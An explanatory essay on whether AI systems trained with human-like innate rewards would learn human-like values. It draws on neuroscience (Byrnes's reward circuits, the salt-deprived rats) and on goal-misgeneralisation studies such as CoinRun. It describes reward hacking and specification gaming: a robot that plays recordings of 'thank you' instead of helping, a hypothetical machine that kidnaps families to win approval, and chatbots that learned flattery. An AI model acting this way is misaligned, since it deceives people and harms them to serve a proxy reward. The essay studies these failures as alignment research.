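Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. A simple estimate of a trait's heritability is therefore twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins' scores on a test of religious values correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins' at 0.35, the estimate is 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.50. This assumes that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments.

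Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, drawn from studies of more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability was 49%, and growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Another analysis, of 134 studies, found a heritability of about 40% for the main personality traits. Miller treats these traits as partly differences in what people find rewarding. He also notes that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller would expect heritability to fall with age if genes only set up a few rewards before birth and experience shaped the rest.

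A trait can be highly heritable without being hard-wired. Talent for basketball is probably heritable because height is, but nobody thinks the genome contains a circuit for basketball. Turner gives the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable although our ancestors had little need for it. He suggests genes affect it through the settings of the learning process, such as how readily connections change in certain brain regions or how cells first wire up. Conversely, genes build feet, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero because almost all the variation in how many feet people have comes from accidents. Pope's first guess, that the heritability of any behavioural trait is about half, nearly matches the average in the twin studies.

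Byrnes explains the rise with age through innate rewards. Suppose a girl's reward circuits would make authoritarian politics appealing to her, but she has never heard anyone make the case for it. She cannot hold that view as a child. By adulthood she has met more people and read more books, so she has had many chances to find ideas that suit her. Innate rewards can also change during life, as sexual desire does at puberty. Byrnes's explanation fits the figures, although he says he doesn't know what reward circuit could affect someone's politics this way.

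Miller also argued that if genes could not produce a fear of death because they cannot locate the concept, they could not produce a spine or a retina either, since the genome has no access to the finished organ. Shard theorists replied that natural selection can certainly favour people who avoid death, but that they were asking what selection changes in the developing brain to make people avoid it. Babies are born with a blink reflex, but not with a fear of death in the abstract or a desire for banknotes. Miller pointed out that jumping spiders have eyes that detect predators behind them, which protect the spider without any concept of death. Turner accepted this, and by the end the two agreed on most points. Miller still worries that calling a motive "learned" discourages people from asking what it evolved to do, and he thinks this has happened with jealousy.

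The twin studies are therefore compatible with both hard-wired values and values learned from innate rewards, but they make it unlikely that genes contribute only a short list of rewards shared by everyone. Ordinary genetic differences seem to shift people's values noticeably, perhaps by altering how strongly each reward acts or how fast different parts of the brain learn. If so, a machine with the right rewards but very different learning settings might develop values that differ more from any human's than people's values differ from one another.

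### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is mostly hardwired and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. When the body runs short of food, for example, the Steering Subsystem produces the feeling of hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for finding food, and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain.

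Each subsystem does its own sensory processing. Visual information goes to the cortex, which learns to recognise objects, and also to the superior colliculus in the brainstem, which responds to a few innate patterns. A dark shape growing in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a diving bird, and mice seem to have a circuit that links this pattern directly to running away. The genome could not specify such a link from the cortex because the cells that will learn the pattern there, if any do, are not fixed in advance.

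A 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which Asterisk cites, supports the division. It found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the genome's detailed instructions for the brain were for these regions. The evidence is indirect because the same regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which may need many cell types of their own.

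Byrnes separates the drives that any general intelligence would probably need from those that make people human. He expects an intelligent machine to need curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps an innate tendency to attend to people or language. He puts social instincts in the second group. Byrnes has known high-functioning sociopaths who made elaborate plans and could explain what honour and justice require but did not feel moved by either. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that intelligence alone would not give a machine human social motives. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes.

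### How a built-in signal finds a learned concept

The Steering Subsystem has no concept of a lemon, but people's mouths water when they think of one. Byrnes's five-step explanation of cases like this also answers the problem of addresses.

1. Acid reaches the tongue, and an innate circuit in the brainstem releases saliva.
2. The genome also builds a predictor in the Learning Subsystem. It receives weak connections from many cells in the cortex, and its job is to predict the acid signal shortly before it arrives.
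3. Each time the signal arrives unexpectedly, the connections from recently active cells grow stronger. When the predictor expects acid and none comes, those connections weaken.
4. The cells that represent lemons are often active just before the signal, so their connections become strong wherever in the cortex they happen to be.
5. The predictor's output goes to a fixed place in the brainstem. When the person thinks of a lemon, the predictor becomes active and the brainstem releases saliva.

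The genome has to specify the predictor, the signal that trains it and the connection that carries its output. It doesn't have to specify where the brain represents the concept of a lemon, because the predictor learns this through training.

A simple learning rule shows how. Let x be 1 for each active cell and 0 for the others, and let w be the strength of that cell's connection. The prediction p is the sum of w × x over all the cells. With s for the acid signal and η for the learning rate, each connection changes by

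w ← w + η(s − p)x

Suppose that η is 0.5, all connections start at zero, and only two cells matter, one representing a lemon and the other a kitchen. The person first tastes a lemon in the kitchen, so s = 1, p = 0 and both connections rise to 0.5. The person is then in the kitchen without a lemon. The prediction is 0.5 but s is 0, so the kitchen connection falls to 0.25. After two more rounds of each, the lemon connection is 0.72 and the kitchen connection is 0.14. The person's mouth now waters far more at the thought of a lemon than in an ordinary kitchen. This rule corrects a prediction, whereas the reinforcement that forms a shard rewards an action.

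Byrnes calls such a predictor a Thought Assessor. According to Asterisk, he expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the extended striatum, a set of structures beneath the cortex. One estimates how rewarding a thought is overall, while others predict particular reactions, such as crying or goosebumps. In one of his best-developed examples, an innate circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the person is basically safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. Researchers have found circuits of this sort in tickled rats. Byrnes proposes that a predictor trained on this reaction could later respond to a joke, in which the mild danger is only social.

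Fruit flies offer some support for the idea that brains have many predictors. Their roughly twenty kinds of dopamine cells send signals to separate compartments of the structure where flies learn associations. Songbirds show that an internal comparison can produce a teaching signal. A young bird remembers an older bird's song, and its dopamine cells respond to whether each note it sings comes closer to that memory. These error signals stop when the bird sings to a potential mate. However, as Asterisk acknowledges, nobody has fully worked out how Thought Assessors would fit into the anatomy of the human brain.

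The lemon example also leaves out what happens when the person thinks of lemons without tasting one. Each time, the learning rule would weaken the connection, so daydreaming would gradually erase it. To prevent this, the brain would need some way to learn quickly when the real signal might arrive and slowly at other times. The same difficulty arises in Byrnes's account of social instincts, which includes changes in the learning rate.

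### The salt-deprived rats

An experiment that Robinson and Berridge reported in 2013 shows an innate state acting on a learned cue. They put rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall, soon followed by a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rats' mouths. The rats found the salt water disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. A different lever came before sugar water, and they learned to approach that one.

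The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it, jumping on it and gnawing it, although they received no salt water during this test. Activity also rose in brain regions involved in motivation. The rats had only ever found the salty water unpleasant, so no pleasant experience with it could have taught them to want the lever.

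A system that stores a single value for each cue and updates it after each reward or punishment would behave differently. It would keep its low value for the lever until the rat tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. Byrnes's model can explain the change by separating what the lever predicts from how much the body needs it:

value of the lever = need for salt × predicted saltiness

Suppose the rat expects saltiness at a strength of 0.9. If strong salt counts as −1 for a well-fed rat, the lever is worth −0.9. After the drugs, the hypothalamus changes that value to +1, and the lever is immediately worth +0.9. Only the innate part of the calculation has changed, while the rat's learned prediction stays the same.

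The rats' approach to the salt lever is a problem for any version of shard theory in which past reward explains every want. They had never been rewarded for approaching it, and the only shard they could have formed about it should have kept them away. A shard theorist can accept an innate drive for salt that acts through learned predictions, but that drive would then do more than reinforce whatever preceded a reward.

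One critic objected to saying that evolution installed a goal in the rats, because natural selection favoured reproduction but produced a complicated mechanism that contains no idea of reproduction. Byrnes replied that he was comparing AI designers to the genes that wire up the hypothalamus, not to natural selection. For that comparison, it is encouraging that a fixed circuit can attach a new value to a lever that the rats' ancestors never saw. But salt is an easy case, because the tongue has dedicated receptors for it and the lever predicted it directly, whereas nothing on the tongue or skin reliably detects an insult.

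### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes tries to explain cases like the insult in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint he first posted as an online sketch in 2024. He needs to explain how the brain activity that represents being insulted can trigger an innate reaction even though the cells involved carry no label. His answer again relies on predictors, and on something that makes the person think about the right subject while the predictors learn.

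On this account, the superior colliculus innately detects crude cues that a person is nearby, such as the shape of a face. When one appears, the brainstem draws attention to it and speeds up learning, so the cortex is thinking about that person while a predictor learns to recognise such thoughts. Later the predictor also responds to thoughts of someone who is not there. Other predictors, which learned from one's own pain or pleasure, respond when one imagines someone else's. If a predictor for pain and a predictor for people are active together, the Steering Subsystem can use this as a sign that someone else is suffering. Byrnes thinks such predictors are trained partly in the amygdala.

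His *Social drives 1* (2025) turns this into a set of rewards. The basic idea, much simplified, is

reward = k × f

where f is how good the other person seems to feel, negative if they are in pain, and k is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. A friend's happiness is then rewarding and a friend's pain is unpleasant, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. With an enemy the signs reverse, giving Schadenfreude Reward. When the other person's feelings are about oneself, the corresponding rewards are Approval Reward for a friend and Provocation Reward for an enemy. Approval Reward would explain why people enjoy being admired, and it could be the crude beginning of the desire for status in Kenrick's list.

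Sympathy Reward makes another person's suffering feel bad. A person can escape that feeling by helping, but also by avoiding the news or by no longer thinking of the sufferer as a person. *Social drives 1* discusses both compassion fatigue and dehumanisation. A machine with this drive might also learn to avoid signs of suffering instead of helping.

Neuroscience supports some parts of the circuit Byrnes proposes. Asterisk describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified cells in the mouse hypothalamus involved in loneliness, which makes an isolated mouse seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a circuit in the same region that combines an animal's internal state with social contact to control mating. These findings show that innate circuits can drive social behaviour in mice, but not that the human brain has a predictor for thoughts about other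 people or a switch between friend and enemy. Byrnes offers the full circuit as a hypothesis. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says his examples are meant to suggest the kind of algorithm researchers should look for. He is still revising his views, and in June 2026 he told readers not to bother with *Valence series 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, his earlier account of why people like and admire one another, and directed them to his newer posts.

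One reader of *Social drives 1* raised two cases that don't easily fit its account. The first is a survey in Afghanistan in which 63% of respondents said they would help a wounded enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them. If enemies' pain were simply rewarding, far fewer should say this. The sight of a wound may briefly make k positive, or respondents may have been repeating a moral or religious rule, and a survey of intentions can't distinguish between these explanations. The second is gratitude, which the reader said feels like owing a debt, not like enjoying someone's good opinion.

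A reader of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes's 2025 essay on Approval Reward, asked how social norms begin. If people punish an unfashionable coat because their friends approve of punishing it, Approval Reward can sustain the norm, but someone must have objected to the coat first. Byrnes accepted the point and proposed that social patterns first arise from non-social causes and then become an influence themselves. If he is right, what a person comes to want through Approval Reward depends heavily on what the people around them already approve of, and the same innate drive could support opposite norms in two towns.

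## Whether different networks would arrive at the same goals

If one innate drive can support opposite norms in two towns, networks that share a reward function could also learn different goals. This route to human-like motivation depends on such differences staying small. Supporters point to many similarities between separately trained networks, and between networks and brains, but few of those similarities concern goals.

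### Three kinds of convergence

Separately trained networks can represent the world similarly, behave similarly during training, or pursue similar things outside training. Only the last of these counts as convergence of goals.

There is some evidence that different networks learn similar representations. Pope told Filan that image models and language models develop similar internal geometry in certain respects, despite learning from very different data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) mentions a stronger claim by Huh and colleagues, that models of every kind will converge on true "platonic representations".

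Similar behaviour in training is less surprising, because training pushes every network towards whatever earns reward. Networks can earn the same reward for different reasons, though. Imagine a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end. A network could learn to go right because the coin is there or because the end of the level is there. Let C be the strength of the coin's pull and E the strength of the end's pull. In training they pull the same way:

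π(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E + C)))

If a tester puts the coin to the left of the character, E and C pull in opposite directions, so E + C becomes E − C. The tester could then compare two networks.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Pull of the coin | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Pull of the end of the level | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Probability of going right in training | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probability of going right with the coin on the left | 0.23 | 0.77 |

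Both networks represent the coin and the end of the level, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them in training. Once the coin moves, network A mostly moves toward it and network B mostly moves away from it.

Pope thinks that a network's training data largely determine how it generalises. He told Filan about an experiment in which researchers trained a network to recognise whether a point lay inside a circle. After training, most small changes to the weights altered the radius of the circle that the network used, and few made an exception for a single point. The data had shaped how the network would go on learning. Filan replied that brains and artificial networks learn from different data, so on this view they should turn out quite different. Pope agreed that some parts do. Data also can't explain the difference between networks A and B, which saw the same levels.

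### Blindness and missing hemispheres

Pope's stronger evidence is that blind people and people with only one brain hemisphere seem to have ordinary values. He described the latter as "pretty much identical" in behaviour to everyone else. The clinical literature partly supports him.

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect most of one hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) reports on four adults who had this operation between the ages of three months and twenty years. Three had lost the right hemisphere, which many researchers consider more important for emotion and social life. None was consistently impaired on tests of social and emotional skills. The four also had their brains scanned while watching a short animated film that activates one network of brain regions when viewers think about a character's thoughts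 and feelings, and another when they think about pain or hunger. Both networks looked surprisingly typical in the remaining hemisphere, although they had reorganized differently in each patient.

All four nevertheless described some trouble in everyday social life, such as having few friends or finding it hard to read non-verbal signals. Kliemann and colleagues also excluded anyone with autism, psychosis, bipolar disorder, substance dependence or a past suicide attempt, so their results cannot show how often losing a hemisphere disrupts social development. Patients also have lasting physical losses. *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys* reviews the human cases and lists blindness in half the visual field, a weaker sense of touch and some lingering effects on behaviour. "Pretty much identical" therefore overstates the recovery, though it is remarkable.

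Blind children often take longer to understand other people's minds. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) told children stories in which a character holds a false belief, for instance about where an object is after someone has moved it. Sighted children reached full marks by age eight and visually impaired children by eleven. Among children aged seven to ten, totally blind children scored significantly lower than sighted ones. The researchers then gave 166 visually impaired people aged seven to nineteen a harder test of recognising tactless remarks. Age and verbal ability predicted their scores, but how much they could see did not.

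Researchers disagree about the cause of the delay. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites evidence that it mainly affects children whose blindness has neural causes, and that blind and sighted adults use the same brain regions to think about minds. But Yang and colleagues left out children whose blindness came from brain injury, a brain tumour, encephalitis or premature birth, and still found a delay. Blind children may catch up partly because other people adapt to them. According to *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a 2026 review of early development, parents of blind infants often have to state their feelings and intentions more explicitly. An artificial training environment would not compensate like this unless its designers built that in.

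These studies measure whether people can work out what others think and feel. Neither compares people's moral values, and someone can understand others without caring about them, as the sociopaths Byrnes knew did. Pope's impression that blind people have ordinary values is probably right, but these studies don't test it. Blindness and hemisphere surgery show that human development can tolerate a large change in the senses or the cortex, but they leave in place much of what forms a person, including hunger, pain, language and human parents. A machine would differ from people in its senses, learning system, rewards and upbringing all at once.

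### Psychopathy, culture and other species

Some people develop very different motives from most others despite having ordinary senses and two hemispheres. Psychopathy involves a lasting lack of guilt and concern for other people's suffering, and it can occur in people of normal intelligence from ordinary families. This may be because their innate social rewards are weaker. That would fit the view that similar rewards lead to similar values, but it would also mean that a fairly small change within a human brain can remove concern for others. The rewards in a typical AI training run differ from human ones by far more. If psychopathy instead comes from a difference in how people learn, designers would have to get that part of the learning process right too.

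Culture can change values even when biology stays much the same. Most free people raised in past slaveholding societies accepted slavery, although their innate drives can hardly have differed much from those of people who now find it abhorrent. A defender of convergence could answer that people in both kinds of society love their children, want friends and resent insults, and disagree mainly about who deserves moral consideration. But that disagreement is among the most important for anyone hoping to build a safe machine.

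Other species show what can happen when innate drives differ. Prairie voles usually form lasting pairs, while the closely related montane voles usually do not. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not acquire a human set of motives. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, describes beavers that plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced. People's values are probably as similar as they are because people start with very similar drives. Nobody knows how close a machine's drives would have to be to human ones for it to develop similar values.

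### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers can change one part of an artificial network's training and see which goal results. The best-known experiments use CoinRun, a game much like the one in the example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on randomly generated levels with monsters and obstacles. Each level had a coin that gave a reward of 10, always at the right-hand end next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the networks still avoided the monsters and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the networks kept their skill but used it to pursue a different goal.

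How often a network reaches the coin is a poor measure of whether the coin is its goal, because a character running to the right will often hit a coin that lies on its way. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a network would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Networks trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed the moved coin less often than this baseline predicts. A later study, *CoinRun (2023)*, reports that an ordinary network got the moved coin in about 59% of levels, 3.63 percentage points above the baseline. It notes that the network may have gained this small margin by avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck. A network can therefore get the coin in more than half of the levels without having it as a goal.

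Langosco and colleagues varied the training levels by placing the coin at random in just 2% of them, and networks then pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization (2022)* describes a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training. The resulting network could also find coins elsewhere in the level.

A single system can contain two different substitutes for the intended goal. The networks in CoinRun had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how good each situation was. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, not to seek the position at the wall that the critic had learned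 to value.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape. In a third game, networks earned rewards by opening chests with keys. They trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, they went out of their way to collect more than they could use.

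The researchers report that networks with different random starting points behaved consistently in these experiments. The networks converged on the same goals, but those goals were running right, finding yellow things and hoarding keys. Evidence that networks learn the same goals as one another therefore does little to show that they would learn the same goals as people.

### How much variety training needs

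*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place. It compares an intended goal, such as reaching cheese, with a substitute, such as reaching a corner. If every best way of pursuing the substitute in a level is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal, training on that level cannot make a network give up the substitute.

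Suppose that the total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and that a fraction α of the training levels distinguish the goals. A network that pursues the substitute perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each of these, so

average loss from pursuing the substitute ≤ α

If α is 0.01 and training stops when a network is within 0.02 of the best possible average, a network with the wrong goal can pass.

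In three small maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the fraction of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In two of the games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the fraction reached about 10%. In the third, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

The researchers also tried training methods based on regret, the difference between the most reward a network could have got on a level and the reward it did get. A separate program looks for levels with high regret and makes the network practise them more. When the cheese was usually in the corner, every method of this kind produced the intended goal at 1%. The most advanced version, which used the true highest possible reward for each level, worked in all three games at every fraction tested above zero. When the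 same method estimated the highest reward from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

Regret-based training can find rare cases that expose a wrong goal, but it needs a correct reward in those cases. A programmer can easily write such a reward for reaching cheese. For compassion, the rare cases would include those where someone's cries can be silenced without helping them, and the reward would have to be higher for helping.

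### Why the order of experience might matter

Networks A and B had the same training levels and the same reward, so something else must have differed. It may have been path dependence, where what a network learns early affects what it learns later. Shard theory relies on path dependence in its account of how a baby's simple habit of grabbing juice grows into an ability to plan for juice. An obvious objection is that a gradient step strengthens every connection that would have contributed to the rewarded action. All the goals that fit the reward should then grow together, with no special advantage for the first one.

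An early lead for one goal can fade or last, depending on how the network is built. Suppose the pull toward the coin starts at 0.01 and the pull toward the end of the level at 0.04. If a single weight carries each pull, every rewarded move to the right adds the same amount to both. By the time they add up to 2, the pulls are 0.985 and 1.015, and the early lead hardly matters. In a deep network, an influence passes through several weights. If two equal weights carry each pull, its strength is their product, and the gradient for one weight is proportional to the other. Each pull therefore grows in proportion to its size, so the ratio stays at 1 to 4 and training ends with pulls of 0.4 and 1.6, as in network B.

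The order of experience can have a similar effect. Suppose both pulls start at 0.01 in this two-weight network, with a step size of 1 and no baseline. The network first gets three rewards on levels where it can see only the end, then trains on ordinary levels until the pulls add up to about 2, and finally gets three rewards on levels where it can see only the coin. When the coin and the end later lie in opposite directions, it heads for the end with probability 0.64. If it trained on the same levels in reverse order, it would head for the coin with the same probability.

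It is unclear how strong path dependence is in very large networks. Each weight in a large network needs to change only a little, so the network may behave more like the single-weight case and strengthen every goal that fits. But developers usually train larger networks on more data, which could restore path dependence. Useful circuits might also take over parts of less useful ones early in training and prevent them from developing later. If path dependence is weak, designers cannot expect the effects of good early training to last through later training. They might be able to use strong path dependence, but their results would also depend more on chance.

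### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A direct way to study chance is to repeat a training run with a different random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel did this with language models of 14 million to 410 million weights, using five seeds for each size. They compared the probabilities p and q that two models gave to each possible next word, using

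divergence = sum over words of p × log(p / q)

and averaged the result over many contexts. The divergence is zero when the models make identical predictions.

At first the models all predicted every word with about equal probability. They then learned how common each word is, which made them more alike. Between about 256 and 2,000 training steps they began to use context, and their predictions diverged sharply even though each model was still getting better at prediction. After that they slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended about as different from each other as they had started. On rare words, models were less alike at the end than before training. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need to reach a certain size before its predictions become stable across seeds.

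Other studies find that the seed affects some things more than others. *From Parallels to Divergence (2026)* compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training set-ups. Disagreement between seeds averaged only 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was larger mostly where accuracy was low. *Start Making Sense(s) (2025)* found that small models with different seeds learned to handle ambiguous words along very similar paths, but the components most important for this were in different layers. This is a problem for any plan that relies on finding a motive in the same place in different networks.

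These results all concern predictions and grammar. Larger language models may also agree in some of their preferences, but they have learned from much of the same human text. Studies of goals have used much smaller networks, such as those trained on CoinRun and the maze-solving network that sometimes did not go to the cheese. If goals behave like predictions, separately trained networks should agree most in common situations and least in rare ones. This is only an analogy, but a worrying one, because people would most want to rely on a machine's motives in situations nobody had foreseen.

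### Many motives behind one behaviour

Redwood Research's behavioural selection model is a more general account of why reward leaves goals open. Many different motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so the motive a system ends up with depends on its prior as well as on selection by reward. The prior is how readily the network would develop each motive before reward favours any of them. A simple version is

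influence of a motive after training ∝ prior × selection

Suppose the motive to run to the end of the level starts out four times as influential as the motive to reach the coin. Training on levels where both motives earn the same reward leaves the ratio at 4 to 1, no matter how many of these levels there are. If each batch of levels with a moved coin doubles the relative influence of the coin motive, three batches change the ratio to 1 to 2.

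Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal may have a high prior because it depends on simpler features than the intended one, or because the network achieves it more often. Keys in their maze game are an example of the second reason, since a network looking for chests often comes across keys.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots. A model that gives good answers might want to help people, or it might want them to say that it has helped. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the training data fit both motives equally well, and that training tends to produce whichever mechanism most easily leads to useful behaviour. It treats flattery by chatbots as evidence that training produced the desire for approval. But if human raters preferred flattering answers, the model learned to flatter because training rewarded flattery directly, and the fault lay in the reward.

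The supplement also compares AI training with natural selection, which gave people substitutes such as a taste for sugar instead of a desire to spread their genes. This supports its claim that a learner can end up pursuing something other than what the process that shaped it selected for. But people share most of these substitutes, which is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to reproduce human motives, because the substitutes are the motives to be reproduced. Reproducing them would take both selection through human-like rewards and a human-like prior, which depends on the architecture, the learning rule and what the network has already learned.

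### What an experiment would have to show

A convincing experiment would need a human-like goal with obvious alternatives that could produce the same behavior, and compassion is a good candidate. Researchers could put an artificial agent in a simulated world with other agents that cry out when they are hurt, and reward it when the crying stops. The agent might learn to help, to stop the noise, or to please whoever is watching. During training, helping would achieve all three. The researchers would then tell these goals apart by testing the agent with an injured agent that makes no sound, a button that muffles the cries, and a room with no observer. Before testing, they would have to write down how they expect an agent with each motive to behave, since almost any result would fit some motive invented later.

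The researchers would then vary one thing at a time, starting with the random seed, then the order of experiences, the architecture, the learning rule and the details of the reward. Varying only the seed would show just that one training setup gives consistent results. If agents still helped after moderate changes to the other factors, that would support Pope's view that human values are robust. The researchers should also find out which changes make agents stop helping, because a goal that persisted through every change might come from a feature of the simulated world that has no counterpart elsewhere.

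The researchers would mainly measure how often agents help when helping earns no reward and the rival motives favour something else. As with the invisible coin, they would need to know how often an indifferent agent would help by accident. They could also suppress the agent's internal representation of the injured party and see whether it stops helping. They should give people comparable choices, so that they can compare the differences between agents with the differences between humans. If they trained only twenty agents separately and all of them helped, the true proportion of runs that produce an unhelpful agent could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

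## Architectures and learning rules that human-like goals may need

An agent that learns to help injured companions may do so because of the rewards it receives or because of how its designers built it to learn from those rewards. A designer who wants human-like motives must therefore decide how much of the brain's learning machinery to copy. The eight main candidates are a learned world model, a separate and fixed source of reward, a critic that predicts reward, a body with needs, several drives instead of one score, other agents, learning that continues during use, and a staged childhood. The evidence for most of them consists of arguments and small simulations.

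### A world model and a fixed source of reward

A world model is what a system has learned about how things are and what usually leads to what. It gives an agent more things to want. The baby in Pope and Turner's story could look for a pouch behind it only after learning that pouches still exist when out of sight. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes's essay on how reward shapes the desires of a brain-like machine, gives the example of an adult wanting to visit Paris for years without ever going. The world model is the least disputed of the eight candidates. Pope and Byrnes both include it, and language models show that a network can learn a great deal about the world from prediction alone.

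Byrnes gives his machine one learning process that updates its world model from what it senses and another that updates its desires from reward. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief, but their desires stay the same. If they try a new activity and enjoy it, they gain a desire. The same process can remove desires, as when a person with depression no longer enjoys an old hobby and stops wanting to do it.

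The process that updates desires needs a source of reward, which in the human brain is the mostly hardwired Steering Subsystem. A designer could write equivalent code and keep it outside the learning network, so that learning could not change what gets rewarded. If the network supplied all its own rewards, it might come to reward whatever it already wanted. Animals do not completely separate the source of reward from what they learn, however. Pope told Filan that if a trainer always makes a sound before giving a dog a treat, the sound eventually becomes rewarding in itself. A close copy of the human arrangement would therefore combine a fixed core of rewards with learned predictors that can also act as rewards.

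### Reinforcing actions and judging plans

Policy-gradient methods strengthen past actions, as in the example of the rewarded grab, and actor-critic methods add a critic that learns to predict reward. A common rule for training the critic is temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the critic's estimate for situation s, s′ is the next situation, r is the reward, α is the step size, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bracketed term is the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted. Suppose a child's estimate for a slide starts at 0, each turn on it brings a reward of 1, no reward follows it, and α is 0.5. The estimate rises to 0.5 after one turn, 0.75 after two and 0.88 after three.

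Many actor-critic programs use these estimates only to decide how strongly to reinforce an action the agent has already taken. In Byrnes's design, the machine also uses its world model to imagine plans and its critic to score them before it acts. The difference would matter if the town moved the slide from the playground to the library garden. A simple policy-gradient learner that had strengthened walking to the playground would keep going there until enough visits without the slide weakened the habit. A planner that heard about the move could go to the library at once, because its critic values the slide and its world model now places the slide there.

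This contrast is less clear in large networks. A language model trained with policy gradients can also read that the slide has moved and change its advice, but nobody can point to one part of the model that holds its desires and another that holds its beliefs. Byrnes says that the line between behaviour and desire is clear in a brain-like machine but disputed in today's chatbots. This matters in practice because a designer who wants to freeze a system's desires while it keeps learning facts needs to know where the desires are.

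### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

A policy-gradient update changes how likely the agent is to repeat an action, and the update shrinks once the agent nearly always takes that action. Updating a critic instead changes how much the agent values something, which affects every plan that involves it. Whenever a plan leads somewhere new, it may expose another error in the critic to correct. Byrnes calls this process sculpting, and the longer it continues, the more closely the agent's desires match the reward function, including any mistakes in it.

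Suppose designers want a household robot to value helping, and they give it a reward of 1 whenever its microphone picks up the words "thank you". Its critic has one weight for "I helped someone" and another for "someone thanked me", and it predicts reward by adding the weights that apply. It updates the weights with the same rule that connected the lemon to saliva, at a learning rate of 0.5.

| What the robot does | Weight on helping | Weight on thanks |
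|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 |
| Helps someone who thanks it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plays a recording of "thank you" three times | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Helps three people who say nothing | 0.06 | 0.94 |

After the first thank-you, the critic predicts a reward of 1 for being thanked for help, so more thanks for help would change nothing. The recording and the silent people move the two weights apart. By the end, the critic predicts reward more accurately than before, and the robot would rather play the recording than help. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, and it results in specification gaming, where a system exploits a gap between the reward function and what its designers intended. His more extreme example is a machine that is rewarded for positive human feedback and kidnaps people's families to get it.

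Policy-gradient training can also fit a reward too closely. Pope described a language model over-trained to produce text with positive sentiment. It steered conversations towards a wedding party, and when it couldn't, it ended the document and began a new one about a wedding party. Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Byrnes doubts that this method would suit a capable planner, which he expects to need strategies nobody has tried.

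A designer could instead stop updating the robot's desires after its first thank-you, when it values helping and thanks equally. This is under-sculpting, and it makes the robot's final desires depend on its initial ones. If the weight on thanks had started at 0.4, the same experience would have left weights of 0.3 on helping and 0.7 on thanks. The CoinRun networks that ran past the coin had the same problem, because nothing in their training had corrected the wrong goal. Byrnes describes goal misgeneralisation as the problem that arises when desires fail to update, and specification gaming as the problem that arises when updates make desires worse.

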